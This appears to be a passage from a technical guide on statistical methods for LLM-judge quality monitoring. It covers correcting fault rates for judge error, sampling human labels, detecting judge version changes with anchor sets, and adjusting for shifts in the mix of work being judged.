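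The same comparison arises when an operator wants to certify that the fault rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on the fault rate into a limit on the finding rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the judge's measured accuracy. For the retailer, a 2% fault rate corresponds to a 6.5% finding rate. With 2,000 judged conversations and the labels above, the allowance lowers the pass mark to about 5.3%. An assistant with no faults would still have an expected finding rate of 5%, so it would pass only about two times in three.

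Feng and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies. It did better than human labels alone when the judge was good, but could do worse with a poor one. An ideal version, given the judge's exact error rates, did much better than the actual method. They suggest narrowing this gap with more labels or with prior knowledge of the range the error rates must fall in. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses both error rates in its estimate, and one version of its method lets them vary between kinds of output.

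The case for Rogan–Gladen is therefore that labels collected once can correct the finding rate every week, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error directly, without separating it into sensitivity and false positives:

fault rate = judge's finding rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the labelled outputs

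Suppose the retailer's judge evaluates all 40,000 conversations in a week and marks 6.5% of them as faulty. People then label a random sample of 1,000. The judge marked 63 of these as faulty (6.3%), while the people found 21 (2.1%). The judge's rate was therefore 4.2 percentage points too high on the sample. Subtracting this from 6.5% gives an estimated true fault rate of 2.3% for the week.

The interval's width depends on chance error in both the judge's finding rate and the average difference. With 40,000 verdicts, the error in the finding rate is tiny. The error in the average difference depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual conversations. Suppose the judge caught 17 of the 21 faults, missed four, and wrongly marked 46 sound conversations. Those 50 disagreements give a margin of 1.4 points, so the interval runs from 0.9% to 3.7%. The 1,000 human labels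 alone give an estimate of 2.1%, with a narrower interval from 1.2% to 3.0%, so adding the judge has made the estimate less precise.

The standard remedy, described in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), is to take a weighted average of the two estimates. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. In this example, the prediction-powered estimate gets a weight of about a quarter, and the combined estimate is about 2.2%, with an interval from 1.4% to 2.9%. If the weight is chosen well, using the judge can't make the estimate worse, because a useless judge gets a weight of zero.

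### Labelling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

Both methods so far used labels on outputs drawn without regard to the judge's verdict, but the verdict is useful for deciding which outputs people should read. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the judge passed more than 930, and nearly all of those are sound.

The retailer can instead draw a random sample from the flagged conversations and another from the unflagged ones, then weight each by its share of the traffic:

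fault rate = finding rate × faulty share of flagged + (1 − finding rate) × faulty share of unflagged

Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of conversations. People read 300 flagged conversations and find 74 faulty, and read 700 unflagged ones and find 3 faulty. The estimated fault rate for all conversations is 0.065 × 24.7% + 0.935 × 0.43%, or 2.0%, with an interval from about 1.5% to 2.6%.

| Use of 1,000 human labels | Estimate | 95% interval |
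|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.4% | 0.6% to 4.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 2.3% | 0.9% to 3.7% |
| Human labels alone | 2.1% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 2.2% | 1.4% to 2.9% |
| Flagged and unflagged sampled separately | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.6% |

The first four rows use the same random sample. To estimate a fault rate of 2% with a margin of half a percentage point, the retailer would need about 3,000 random labels without the judge, 2,500 with the best-weighted combination, and 1,200 with separate samples. At three minutes a label, using separate samples saves about 90 hours compared with working without the judge.

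The last method's estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three faults found among the unflagged conversations. Feng and colleagues warn that the usual approximations lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest the exact Clopper–Pearson method. Here it puts the faulty share of unflagged conversations between 0.09% and 1.25%. At the top of that range, the judge would miss about two in five faults, twice the share in the central estimate, so the retailer should not make the unflagged sample too small.

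The retailer also has to keep the weights when it measures the judge's accuracy from these labels. If it pooled the labels without weights, the judge would appear to have caught 74 of 77 faults, a sensitivity of 96%. Weighted by traffic, the flagged faults make up 1.6% of conversations and the unflagged ones 0.4%, so the sensitivity is 80%.

MagicSchool's production figures illustrate how checking only flagged evaluations could leave many faults uncounted. A second model re-examined the judges' 140,000 findings and corroborated about 8,400 of them, or 0.34% of all evaluations. If the judges had missed a fault in just 0.5% of the other 2.36 million evaluations, there would be 11,800 more faults, and the total would be more than twice as high.

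### Why a judge often saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels any correction of this kind can save. If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, even unlimited judge verdicts improve the estimate no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

The proof first finds the best possible estimator. The operator has three unknowns: the fault rate and the judge's two error rates. Outputs that only the judge has read reveal the finding rate, but only the human labels show how findings relate to faults. Dorner and colleagues used the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that sets a floor under the variance of any unbiased estimator, and showed that the best-weighted prediction-powered estimate reaches that floor. The judge therefore multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

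1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels.

They then looked for the largest ρ² that a judge of this kind could have. Suppose 2% of the retailer's conversations are faulty, or 800 out of 40,000. A judge no more accurate than the assistant makes at least 800 mistakes. Its ρ² is highest when it catches every fault and makes only 800 mistakes, all on sound conversations. It then flags 800 faulty conversations and 800 sound ones, so ρ² is 0.49 and the multiplier is 1.96. As faults become rarer, this maximum ρ² approaches one half and the multiplier approaches two.

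In monitoring, whether the condition holds depends mostly on how rare faults are. The retailer's judge is right about 94.7% of conversations, while the assistant succeeds on 98%, so the limit applies even if the judge is a much more capable model. At a fault rate of 1%, a judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time to avoid the limit. Two is the maximum multiplier under this limit, and the retailer's judge has an expected multiplier of about 1.2.

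High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels. A judge that flagged a random 2% of conversations would agree with the truth 96% of the time, more often than the retailer's judge does, and on average it would report the right fault rate. But its verdicts would contain no information about which conversations were faulty, so it would save no labels.

In experiments with models available in 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the multiplier usually stayed below two even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the multiplier, but the limit of two still held for judges weaker than the evaluated model.

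The limit has several exceptions. Where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a judge could plausibly make half as many mistakes as the model, which raises the ceiling from two to four. The proof also assumes that people label a uniform random sample. Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately breaks that assumption, so the retailer could cut the labels needed for a half-point margin by more than half, from 3,000 to 1,200. Finally, the proof covers only estimators that must work whatever the judge's error rates are. An operator who already knows those rates can do better, but only if they still hold.

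### Labels from another week

Reusing old labels avoids the cost of new ones. Suppose the retailer labelled a large sample in the first week, when 1% of conversations were faulty and the judge marked 5.75% as faulty. The retailer now wants to use those labels to correct the second week's judge-marked rate of 6.5%.

If faults really doubled and the judge's error rates stayed the same, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 2%. Prediction-powered inference gives 1.75% because it subtracts the old difference of 4.75 points, and that difference depends on the fault rate as well as on the judge. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen was also the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased when the labelled data had a different accuracy from the data being judged.

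But suppose the fault rate stayed at 1% and the false-positive rate rose to 6%, giving a finding rate of 6.7%. With the old labels, Rogan–Gladen now gives 2.3% and prediction-powered inference gives 2.0%. Both estimates are at least double the true rate, even though the assistant has not changed. Only labels from the second week would show the error.

Fiedler shows that reusing labels can cause large errors when the model being judged changes. In the biology comparison, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one shared Rogan–Gladen correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points, more than doubling the error. With separate labels for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference with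 separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval missed the true value.

A monitoring team therefore has a reason to collect new labels when the assistant's underlying model is replaced. Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing a corrected figure also report the method, the source and number of labels, and the judge's measured error rates with their intervals. If the judge barely distinguishes good outputs from bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

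Some designs use a stronger judge in place of people. Li runs a cheap judge on every output and an expensive one on a sample, then combines their results by prediction-powered inference. In Li's tests, this detected simulated declines at 21% to 43% of the cost of running the expensive judge on everything. But the result is an estimate of the expensive judge's verdicts, including its errors. Li keeps a separate set of human labels to check it. Combining more judges doesn't remove the need for people either. Kohli tried established methods for weighting the votes of nine models, and even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

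### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that labelers agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. Feng and colleagues say that subjective tasks may need a model in which the true label is uncertain.

Human reviewers' errors distort the estimate in the same way as the judge's. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of faulty conversations and wrongly mark 1% of sound ones as faulty. If 2% of conversations are faulty, they will report about 2.8%. If 1% are faulty, they will report about 1.9%, nearly twice the true rate. More labels from the same reviewers would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

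Some items have no clear correct label. On some of the sentence pairs in Kohli's main test, the hundred people who labelled them split almost evenly among the three possible answers. Whether a support reply "left the question unanswered" can also be a matter of opinion. Having three people label each conversation and taking the majority label removes many careless mistakes, at three times the cost, but it doesn't correct errors that occur because all the reviewers misread the rubric in the same way.

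Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as a fault. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine practitioners building automatic checks for a system that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. As they graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and added or dropped others, which the study calls criteria drift. Several went back to change earlier grades. One said everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting. Three struggled to keep all the criteria in mind at once and wanted to grade each criterion separately.

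The study was small, with sessions of about an hour, and it didn't measure how much such changes would affect a fault rate. But when faults are rare, even a small change in reviewers' strictness can look like a real decline in quality. If the retailer's reviewers began wrongly marking 2% of sound conversations as faulty instead of 1%, the reported fault rate would rise by about one point, as much as if faults had doubled from 1% to 2%. The retailer can test for this by mixing some conversations from earlier weeks into each new batch, without telling reviewers which they are, and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

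## When the judge changes and the outputs do not

In a single day, the share of replies that passed MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge fell from 97% to 11%. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute the drop to a vendor's upgrade of the model behind the judge, not to worse replies. The team had to spend significant time investigating to confirm this.

Few people would believe that a school product's rate of false replies rose from 3% to 89% overnight. The retailer's rise from 5.75% to 6.5% is much easier to believe, but a judge upgrade could also cause it. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day*, which describes how the company evaluates its language models, warns that a two percent change in a score can come from the model or from the judge. Yang and colleagues call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

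### How a judge changes

An operator can change the judge by editing its prompt or settings or by choosing another model, and a vendor can change it without the operator noticing.

An operator calls a hosted model by name, and the vendor can point that name at a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 June 2026 and again on 7 October. An operator whose judge used that name got a new judge both times without editing anything. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

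Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how upgrading a judge model changes its scores by having 12 judges score the same 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included the old and new models from five upgrades, and each upgrade shifted the average score by more than chance would explain.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
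| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, although people often assume it will be stricter. Sonnet became more lenient in one version change and much stricter in the next. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the assumption on proposals for machine-learning research and also found shifts in both directions. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

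Rubric edits can have even larger effects. MagicSchool's judge for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of the benchmark replies. After the team rewrote its rubric and gave it a panel of five runs, it flagged 0.12%. Rewording a rubric can also change the results, even when the standard is meant to stay the same. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the order of the judges from most lenient to strictest stayed nearly the same with the Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of 0.89) but was much less stable with the English one (0.56).

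Settings mattered less in the same study. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, moved no judge's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000. But operators can't always keep their settings. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, and requests that include it now return an error.

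The software that reads the judge's replies can shift the results, just as a change of judge can. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated which of two answers was better, and the software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Nobody had logged how often this happened, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change in accuracy came from the debate. If a new judge formats its verdicts differently, a similar rule could raise or lower a finding rate. Yang and colleagues recommend recording the share of replies the software could read and what it did with the rest.

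A more capable judge may catch faults that the old one missed, but when faults are rare, this can explain only a small rise in findings after an upgrade. At the retailer's 1% fault rate, even a perfect judge would catch just four more faulty conversations in a weekly sample. If an upgrade adds 60 findings, most of them must be false, unless faults were far more common than the retailer thought.

Newer or larger judges aren't reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of the same judge family. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two showed a clear gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a clear gain.

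### Re-scoring old and new outputs with both judges

Suppose a travel company upgrades its judge on 1 May. Its chart shows a finding rate of 4% in April and 7.3% in May. The company has kept the conversations from both months and the records the judge reads, so it can run the old and new judges on both months.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| April's outputs | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| May's outputs | 4.2% | 7.3% |

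On April's outputs, the new judge's rate is 3 points higher than the old one's. The outputs are identical, so this difference comes from the judge. Under the new judge, May's rate is 0.3 points higher than April's, and this difference comes from the outputs. Together they make up the rise on the chart:

rise on the chart = effect of the new judge on old outputs + effect of the new outputs under the new judge

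3.3 points = 3.0 + 0.3

The company can also split the rise the other way. The change in outputs accounts for 0.2 points under the old judge, and switching to the new judge adds 3.1 points on May's outputs. In both splits, the change of judge accounts for more than 90% of the rise. The two splits differ only slightly, but a large difference would suggest that the new judge treats May's kind of output differently from April's.

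The two extra passes over the retailer's 2,000 conversations would cost about $6 at the strong-judge price Li assumes, or about $62 if the conversations are ten times as long.

Judges don't always give the same verdict twice, so the company should also run one judge twice on the same outputs to see how many verdicts change by chance. Zhang and Yang did this with three pairs of old and new judges, comparing which proposals each judge placed in its top 30%. The share of that group that changed was 12 to 35 percentage points higher when they replaced the judge than when they re-ran the same one.

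Re-scoring doesn't show which judge is right, so people have to read the conversations on which the judges disagree. If the old judge marked 80 of 2,000 conversations sampled in April and the new one marked 140, they disagree on at least 60, which would take about three hours to read at three minutes each. If most of the conversations that only the new judge marked contain real faults, April's service was worse than the company thought. If few do, the new judge mostly raises more false alarms. Either way, the 3-point difference doesn't show that the assistant got worse in May.

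The old judge may become unavailable before anyone runs this test. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. Sunkavalli could still compare it with Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays because the old scores had been saved.

The travel company would be in a similar position. It has April's 4% on record, and the new judge can still score April's outputs, which is enough to calculate the split into 3.0 and 0.3 points. But the company can no longer check the split in the other direction or measure how consistently the old judge repeated its verdicts. If it had deleted April's outputs, it couldn't separate the two causes.

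A new judge might also be worse at judging older, weaker outputs. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested this with judges trained on answers from stronger models. These judges scored weaker models' answers about as well as judges trained on those weaker answers, although the mismatch still reduced their accuracy somewhat.

### A separate alarm for the judge

Crossed re-scoring is useful once somebody suspects the judge. Li's *Who Drifted* describes a monitor that checks the judge continuously, alongside the live outputs.

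Before monitoring starts, the operator chooses an anchor set, which in Li's main tests is 200 outputs that people have already scored. The outputs and their human scores then stay fixed. At every fifth item in the live stream, the monitor picks one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again.

The monitor then calculates the gap between the judge's score and the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

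gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the people agree. The baseline is the average gap when the original judge scored the whole anchor set. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, people gave an answer 0.75, and the judge now gives it 0.5. The gap is then 0.375. This is some evidence that the judge has become stricter, but a single low gap could easily be chance.

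One alarm already watches the live scores for a decline. A second alarm accumulates evidence from the anchors. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, and after each anchor it multiplies the total by

1 + bet × (baseline − gap)

With a bet of 1, the gap above multiplies the total by 1.125. The monitor sets each bet using only earlier gaps. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, so by Ville's inequality the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

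With five rubrics, the monitor keeps ten such totals, one for stricter and one for more lenient scoring on each rubric. The alarm goes off when any total reaches 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitor runs. The monitor can therefore check after every anchor. In Li's comparison, an ordinary test repeated that often raised false alarms on most unchanged streams.

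If the live alarm goes off first, the monitor waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window, before it blames the system. It then returns one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither alarm has gone off.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm has gone off, either before the live alarm or no later than the end of the guard window.
- **System:** the live alarm has gone off, and the anchor alarm has not gone off by the end of the guard window.

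A decline in the assistant can't change the anchor gaps, because each gap depends only on an old output, an old human score and the current judge. If the assistant gets worse and the judge stays the same, the chance of a mistaken "judge" verdict is therefore at most 10%.

The opposite mistake, blaming the system when the judge has changed, has no such limit. A stricter judge lowers both the live scores and the anchor scores, so it can set off both alarms. If the live alarm goes off first and the guard window ends before the anchor alarm does, the monitor wrongly attributes the drop to the system. In the conclusion, Li claims a guarantee against this mistake, but the proof covers only mistaken "judge" verdicts.

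The anchor alarm compares the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores with a baseline. The human scores are fixed, so they cancel out in this comparison, leaving only the change in the judge's own scores. Their main use is to show whether a changed judge has moved closer to people's judgement or further from it. An operator that only wants to know whether its judge has changed can therefore re-score stored outputs that nobody has labelled.

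### How well the anchor alarm worked

Li tested the monitor on two public datasets with human ratings: HelpSteer2, which contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. Each run used a stream of 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and Li repeated each condition 60 times with different random draws. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 30% of the live items, and a cheaper Gemini model scored all of them.

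Li made two real changes to the judge. In the first, Li replaced the main judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper calls this a silent version bump, although its appendix says the new model is smaller. The new judge's average scores were up to 0.07 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. In the second, Li kept the model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. This lowered average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of HelpSteer2's five rubrics, and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

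| Test and correct verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash: "judge" | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 300 items: "judge" | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Real decline, same judge: "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change: "none" | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The stricter prompt is a harder test than the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash because it lowered the live scores and could set off the live alarm as well. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised scores, and the live alarm responds only to falling scores, so the monitor was very unlikely to mistake this switch for a change in the system. In the ten runs where the monitor missed the switch, its verdict was "none".

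With a guard window of 50 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the system in 29 of the 120 stricter-prompt runs on HelpSteer2, compared with 10 when the window was 300 items. The monitor caught the same number of real declines with the longer window but took longer to reach a verdict. On TL;DR, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, the longer window reduced wrong verdicts from five to none.

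With too few anchors, the method often attributes a change in the judge to the system, which could lead an operator to roll back a healthy assistant. Li also tested an artificial judge change that lowered scores by 0.25. With 200 anchors, re-scored at every fifth item, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the system in none of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and six of 120 on TL;DR. With 50 anchors, re-scored at every twentieth item, it did so in 98 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 on TL;DR.

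Anchors don't help the monitor detect real declines. On HelpSteer2, the monitor raised no alarm in 17 of the 60 runs with a real decline, and wrongly attributed the decline to a change in the judge in another two. These declines were designed to be hard to detect. Each was confined to one topic and one rubric, and affected answers that the cheap judge rated highly. Catching more of them would require the strong judge to score more live items.

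The monitor costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item, or about 0.7 times as much on HelpSteer2 with the longest guard window. Anchor scoring accounts for 0.2. The retailer already judges 2,000 conversations a week, so adding one anchor for every five conversations would add 400 judge calls a week, for about $0.62. Labelling 200 anchors would take about ten hours. On HelpSteer2, the monitor detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash after a median of about 500 live items, which is less than two days of the retailer's sample.

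These are good results for such a small addition, but they come from simulated streams and only two real judge changes. Li also drew the anchors from the same datasets as the live items, so the two closely resembled each other.

### Old anchors, different traffic and joint changes

Suppose the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and updates the policy in the judge's prompt. Some anchors contain replies that promise 30 days, and people labelled those replies correct at the time. The updated judge marks them as faulty, which sets off the anchor alarm.

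The alarm correctly indicates that the judge has changed, but the retailer would be wrong to conclude that the judge has become less accurate. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors by the current standard and setting a new baseline. Ageing labels alone can't set off the alarm, because an unchanged judge would still give the same anchors the same scores.

Anchors that differ from current traffic are a more serious problem. On Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, or about 13% of the 1,000-point scale. On four sets of English essays with their own rubrics, its scores were higher by about 3% of the scale on average. An operator with Portuguese anchors and English traffic would have expected scores to fall sharply after switching to Sonnet 4.6, but they would have risen slightly.

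Zhang and Yang found that, within a single kind of work, anchors overstated one change of judge and understated another. They compared 48 anchors, half of them chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, with a larger pool of proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but on the pool the difference was only 0.11 and could have been chance. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

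The retailer should therefore draw most of its anchors at random from recent traffic. But at a fault rate of 1%, 200 random conversations would include only about two faulty ones. The retailer could use them to check whether the judge marks more sound conversations as faulty than before, but would learn almost nothing about whether it misses more faults. For that, the retailer needs to add known faulty conversations and report the judge's results on them separately. Even well-chosen anchors can't reveal loss of fit, which arises from new outputs that a fixed set doesn't contain.

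Pass/fail verdicts also need more anchors than numerical scores do. Re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes at least 86% of the time, and the smallest change needed about 100. But if the retailer's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6%, 200 sound anchor conversations would produce only about two extra findings.

Suppose re-running an unchanged judge adds findings to 1% of conversations and removes them from another 1%. At the usual 5% significance level, the retailer would need to re-score about 1,800 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This would cost about $3 at Li's price, and nobody would have to label the conversations.

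The judge and the system can also change together, for instance when a company moves its assistant and its judge to a vendor's new models in the same week. Li's monitor returns the verdict "judge" in such cases, because live scores from a changed judge are unreliable. With the stricter prompt and the longest guard window, it returned that verdict in 53 of the 60 joint-change runs on HelpSteer2. Li counts these verdicts as correct, but each of the 53 runs also contained a real decline that the monitor didn't report.

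Crossed re-scoring can separate the effect of a new judge from a change in the outputs. Suppose the travel company had replaced both models on 1 May, and May's outputs scored 6.5% under the old judge and 10.5% under the new one. The chart would show a rise from 4% to 10.5%. Of that 6.5-point rise, 3.0 points would come from the new judge and 3.5 from the outputs.

The old judge is especially useful here because a new judge related to the new assistant could miss some of the assistant's faults. Kim and colleagues found that judges tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves. Changing the assistant and the judge a few weeks apart makes the cause of a rise much easier to find.

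### Pinning a judge or upgrading it

Pinning a judge means requesting one dated version by name, so that the vendor can't switch it to a newer model. This removes the most obvious cause of unannounced changes and keeps the judge's verdicts comparable from week to week, but only until the vendor retires that version.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew the model from the Claude API on 30 November. MagicSchool's published configuration used that model for 12 of its 21 judges. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models but doesn't currently give the public access to them.

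OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. Its schedule gives GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. It has also scheduled its Evals product to shut down on 30 November 2026, so operators who ran judges there have to move them to other software even if they keep the same model.

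An operator can keep using the same open-weight model indefinitely by storing the files and running them itself. A pinned version on a vendor's service is a weaker guarantee because the vendor may still change the software or hardware that runs the model, so regular anchor checks are still worthwhile. A pinned judge also keeps missing the same problems, and it can become less suited to evaluating the outputs as they change.

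The alternative is to upgrade the judge and restart the baseline, most simply by treating the new judge's first few weeks as normal. But if the assistant declined at the same time, the new baseline will include that decline. With the joint change above, the travel company would accept 10.5% as normal and never learn that its service had got worse.

Running both judges on the same outputs before switching is much safer. OpenAI gives similar advice for any model replacement. Sunkavalli simulated changing the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 without this step, and a group of students whose writing hadn't changed appeared to decline by 133 points. Calibrating each version separately against 100 human-scored essays reduced the average false decline to 0.1 points, and 95% of individual calibrations were within about 13 points of the correct level.

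However, correcting the average doesn't make two judges interchangeable. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before a switch, using items of known quality, to find out how the judges differ. If the new judge cannot distinguish good items from bad, the operator should not use it. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific reasons for each one. If the new judge ranks items differently, by more than rankings vary when the same judge is re-run, the operator should re-score the old outputs or keep the old judge. Adjusting the scores is enough only if their general level is all that has changed.

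Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for this test after seeing some of their data, so the exact numbers are provisional. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 warranted an adjustment under this test. On the larger pool, the two judges put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off before the adjustment and still put 19% there after it.

The retailer's best policy is to pin its judge to one version and upgrade on a date it chooses, while the old version is still available. Re-scoring the previous 12 weeks of samples with the new judge would take 24,000 calls, or about $37 at Li's price, and would let the retailer redraw its chart with one judge throughout. It should then reset its 6% alert from the redrawn chart, because the new judge could put ordinary weeks above 6% or bad weeks below it.

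## When the work being judged changes

The retailer's finding rate rose from 5.75% to 6.5% in a week. Suppose the judge stayed the same, and the assistant did as well on each kind of request in the second week as in the first. In each week the judge marked 14% of refund disputes and 3% of all other conversations.

| | Refund disputes | Findings | Other conversations | Findings | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
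| First week | 500 | 70 | 1,500 | 45 | 115 |
| Second week | 636 | 89 | 1,364 | 41 | 130 |

The whole rise comes from a change in the case mix. Refund disputes grew from 25% of the sample to about 32%, and the judge marks them more often than other cases.

### A code reviewer's figures

The size of the work can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes an automated reviewer that the company runs on nearly every code change its engineers propose. A team of AI agents looks for bugs, tries to filter out false alarms and posts the rest as comments. The reviewer reports issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues per change, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5 per change.

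Suppose a company's engineers make changes of only these two sizes. If 10% of the changes are large, the finding rate is

0.10 × 84% + 0.90 × 31% = 36.3%

If large changes grow to 30% of the total, it is

0.30 × 84% + 0.70 × 31% = 46.9%

The rate has risen by 10.6 percentage points, but the reviewer has findings on the same share of large changes as before and the same share of small ones.

The work a deployed AI system does can change substantially within months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated market value of the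 average task also rose by 27%, so the work was probably changing within these categories too.

### Reweighting to the old mix

An operator can remove the effect of a changed mix by asking what the new finding rate would have been with the old mix:

reweighted rate = sum over all kinds of work of (old share × new finding rate)

For the code reviewer this gives 0.10 × 84% + 0.90 × 31%, or 36.3%, and the rise disappears. For the retailer it gives 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 3%, or 5.75%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates between older and younger populations.

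Reweighting can also reveal an improvement when the raw rate rises. Suppose the share of large changes grew from 10% to 30%, while the reviewer's finding rate fell to 80% on large changes and 29% on small ones. The raw rate would still rise from 36.3% to 44.3%, but the reweighted rate would fall to 34.1%.

The method corrects only for the categories the operator has recorded. If the retailer's refund disputes have become more complicated, reweighting by type of request won't account for that. The method also can't weight a new type of request, because that type had no share of the earlier requests. The retailer should report each new type separately until there are a few weeks of data on it.

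Some categories are risky to reweight by because the assistant can influence them. If its answers become less clear, customers ask again and conversations get longer. Long conversations tend to have more findings, so reweighting by length would hide part of a real decline. The type of request is safer, because the customer chooses it before the assistant replies.

Adjusting for size is harder with code, because the size of a change depends on both the task and the writer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 changes at a software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. After that order, changes labelled as AI-written had about 56% more lines than the others. Adjusting for size is fair if engineers gave the AI bigger jobs, but it hides a fault if the AI wrote more code than the job needed.

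### Findings per change, per line and per message

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Large changes average 7.5 issues and small ones 0.5, so large changes look worse per change. But large changes have more than 1,000 lines and small ones fewer than 50, so small changes look worse per line, with more than 10 issues per 1,000 lines compared with fewer than 7.5.

The same shift in the mix therefore moves the measures in opposite directions. The table assumes that large changes average 2,000 lines and small changes average 25 lines.

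| | 10% large changes | 30% large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a finding | 36.3% | 46.9% |
| Issues per change | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Issues per change are a good guide to reviewers' workload. Issues per line come closer to measuring how error-prone the code is, but they treat all lines as equally risky, which doesn't fit Anthropic's figures. If every line had the same independent chance of a finding, a rate of 31% on small changes would imply a rate above 99.9% on large ones, but the actual rate is 84%. Perhaps faults cluster, or large changes contain a lot of repetitive code, or the reviewer misses more in them.

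Anthropic also gives large or complex changes more agents and a deeper read, so some of the gap between 84% and 31% may come from the extra effort. Reweighting by size still works as long as that policy stays the same. If Anthropic started giving small changes a deeper read, that would be a change to the judge.

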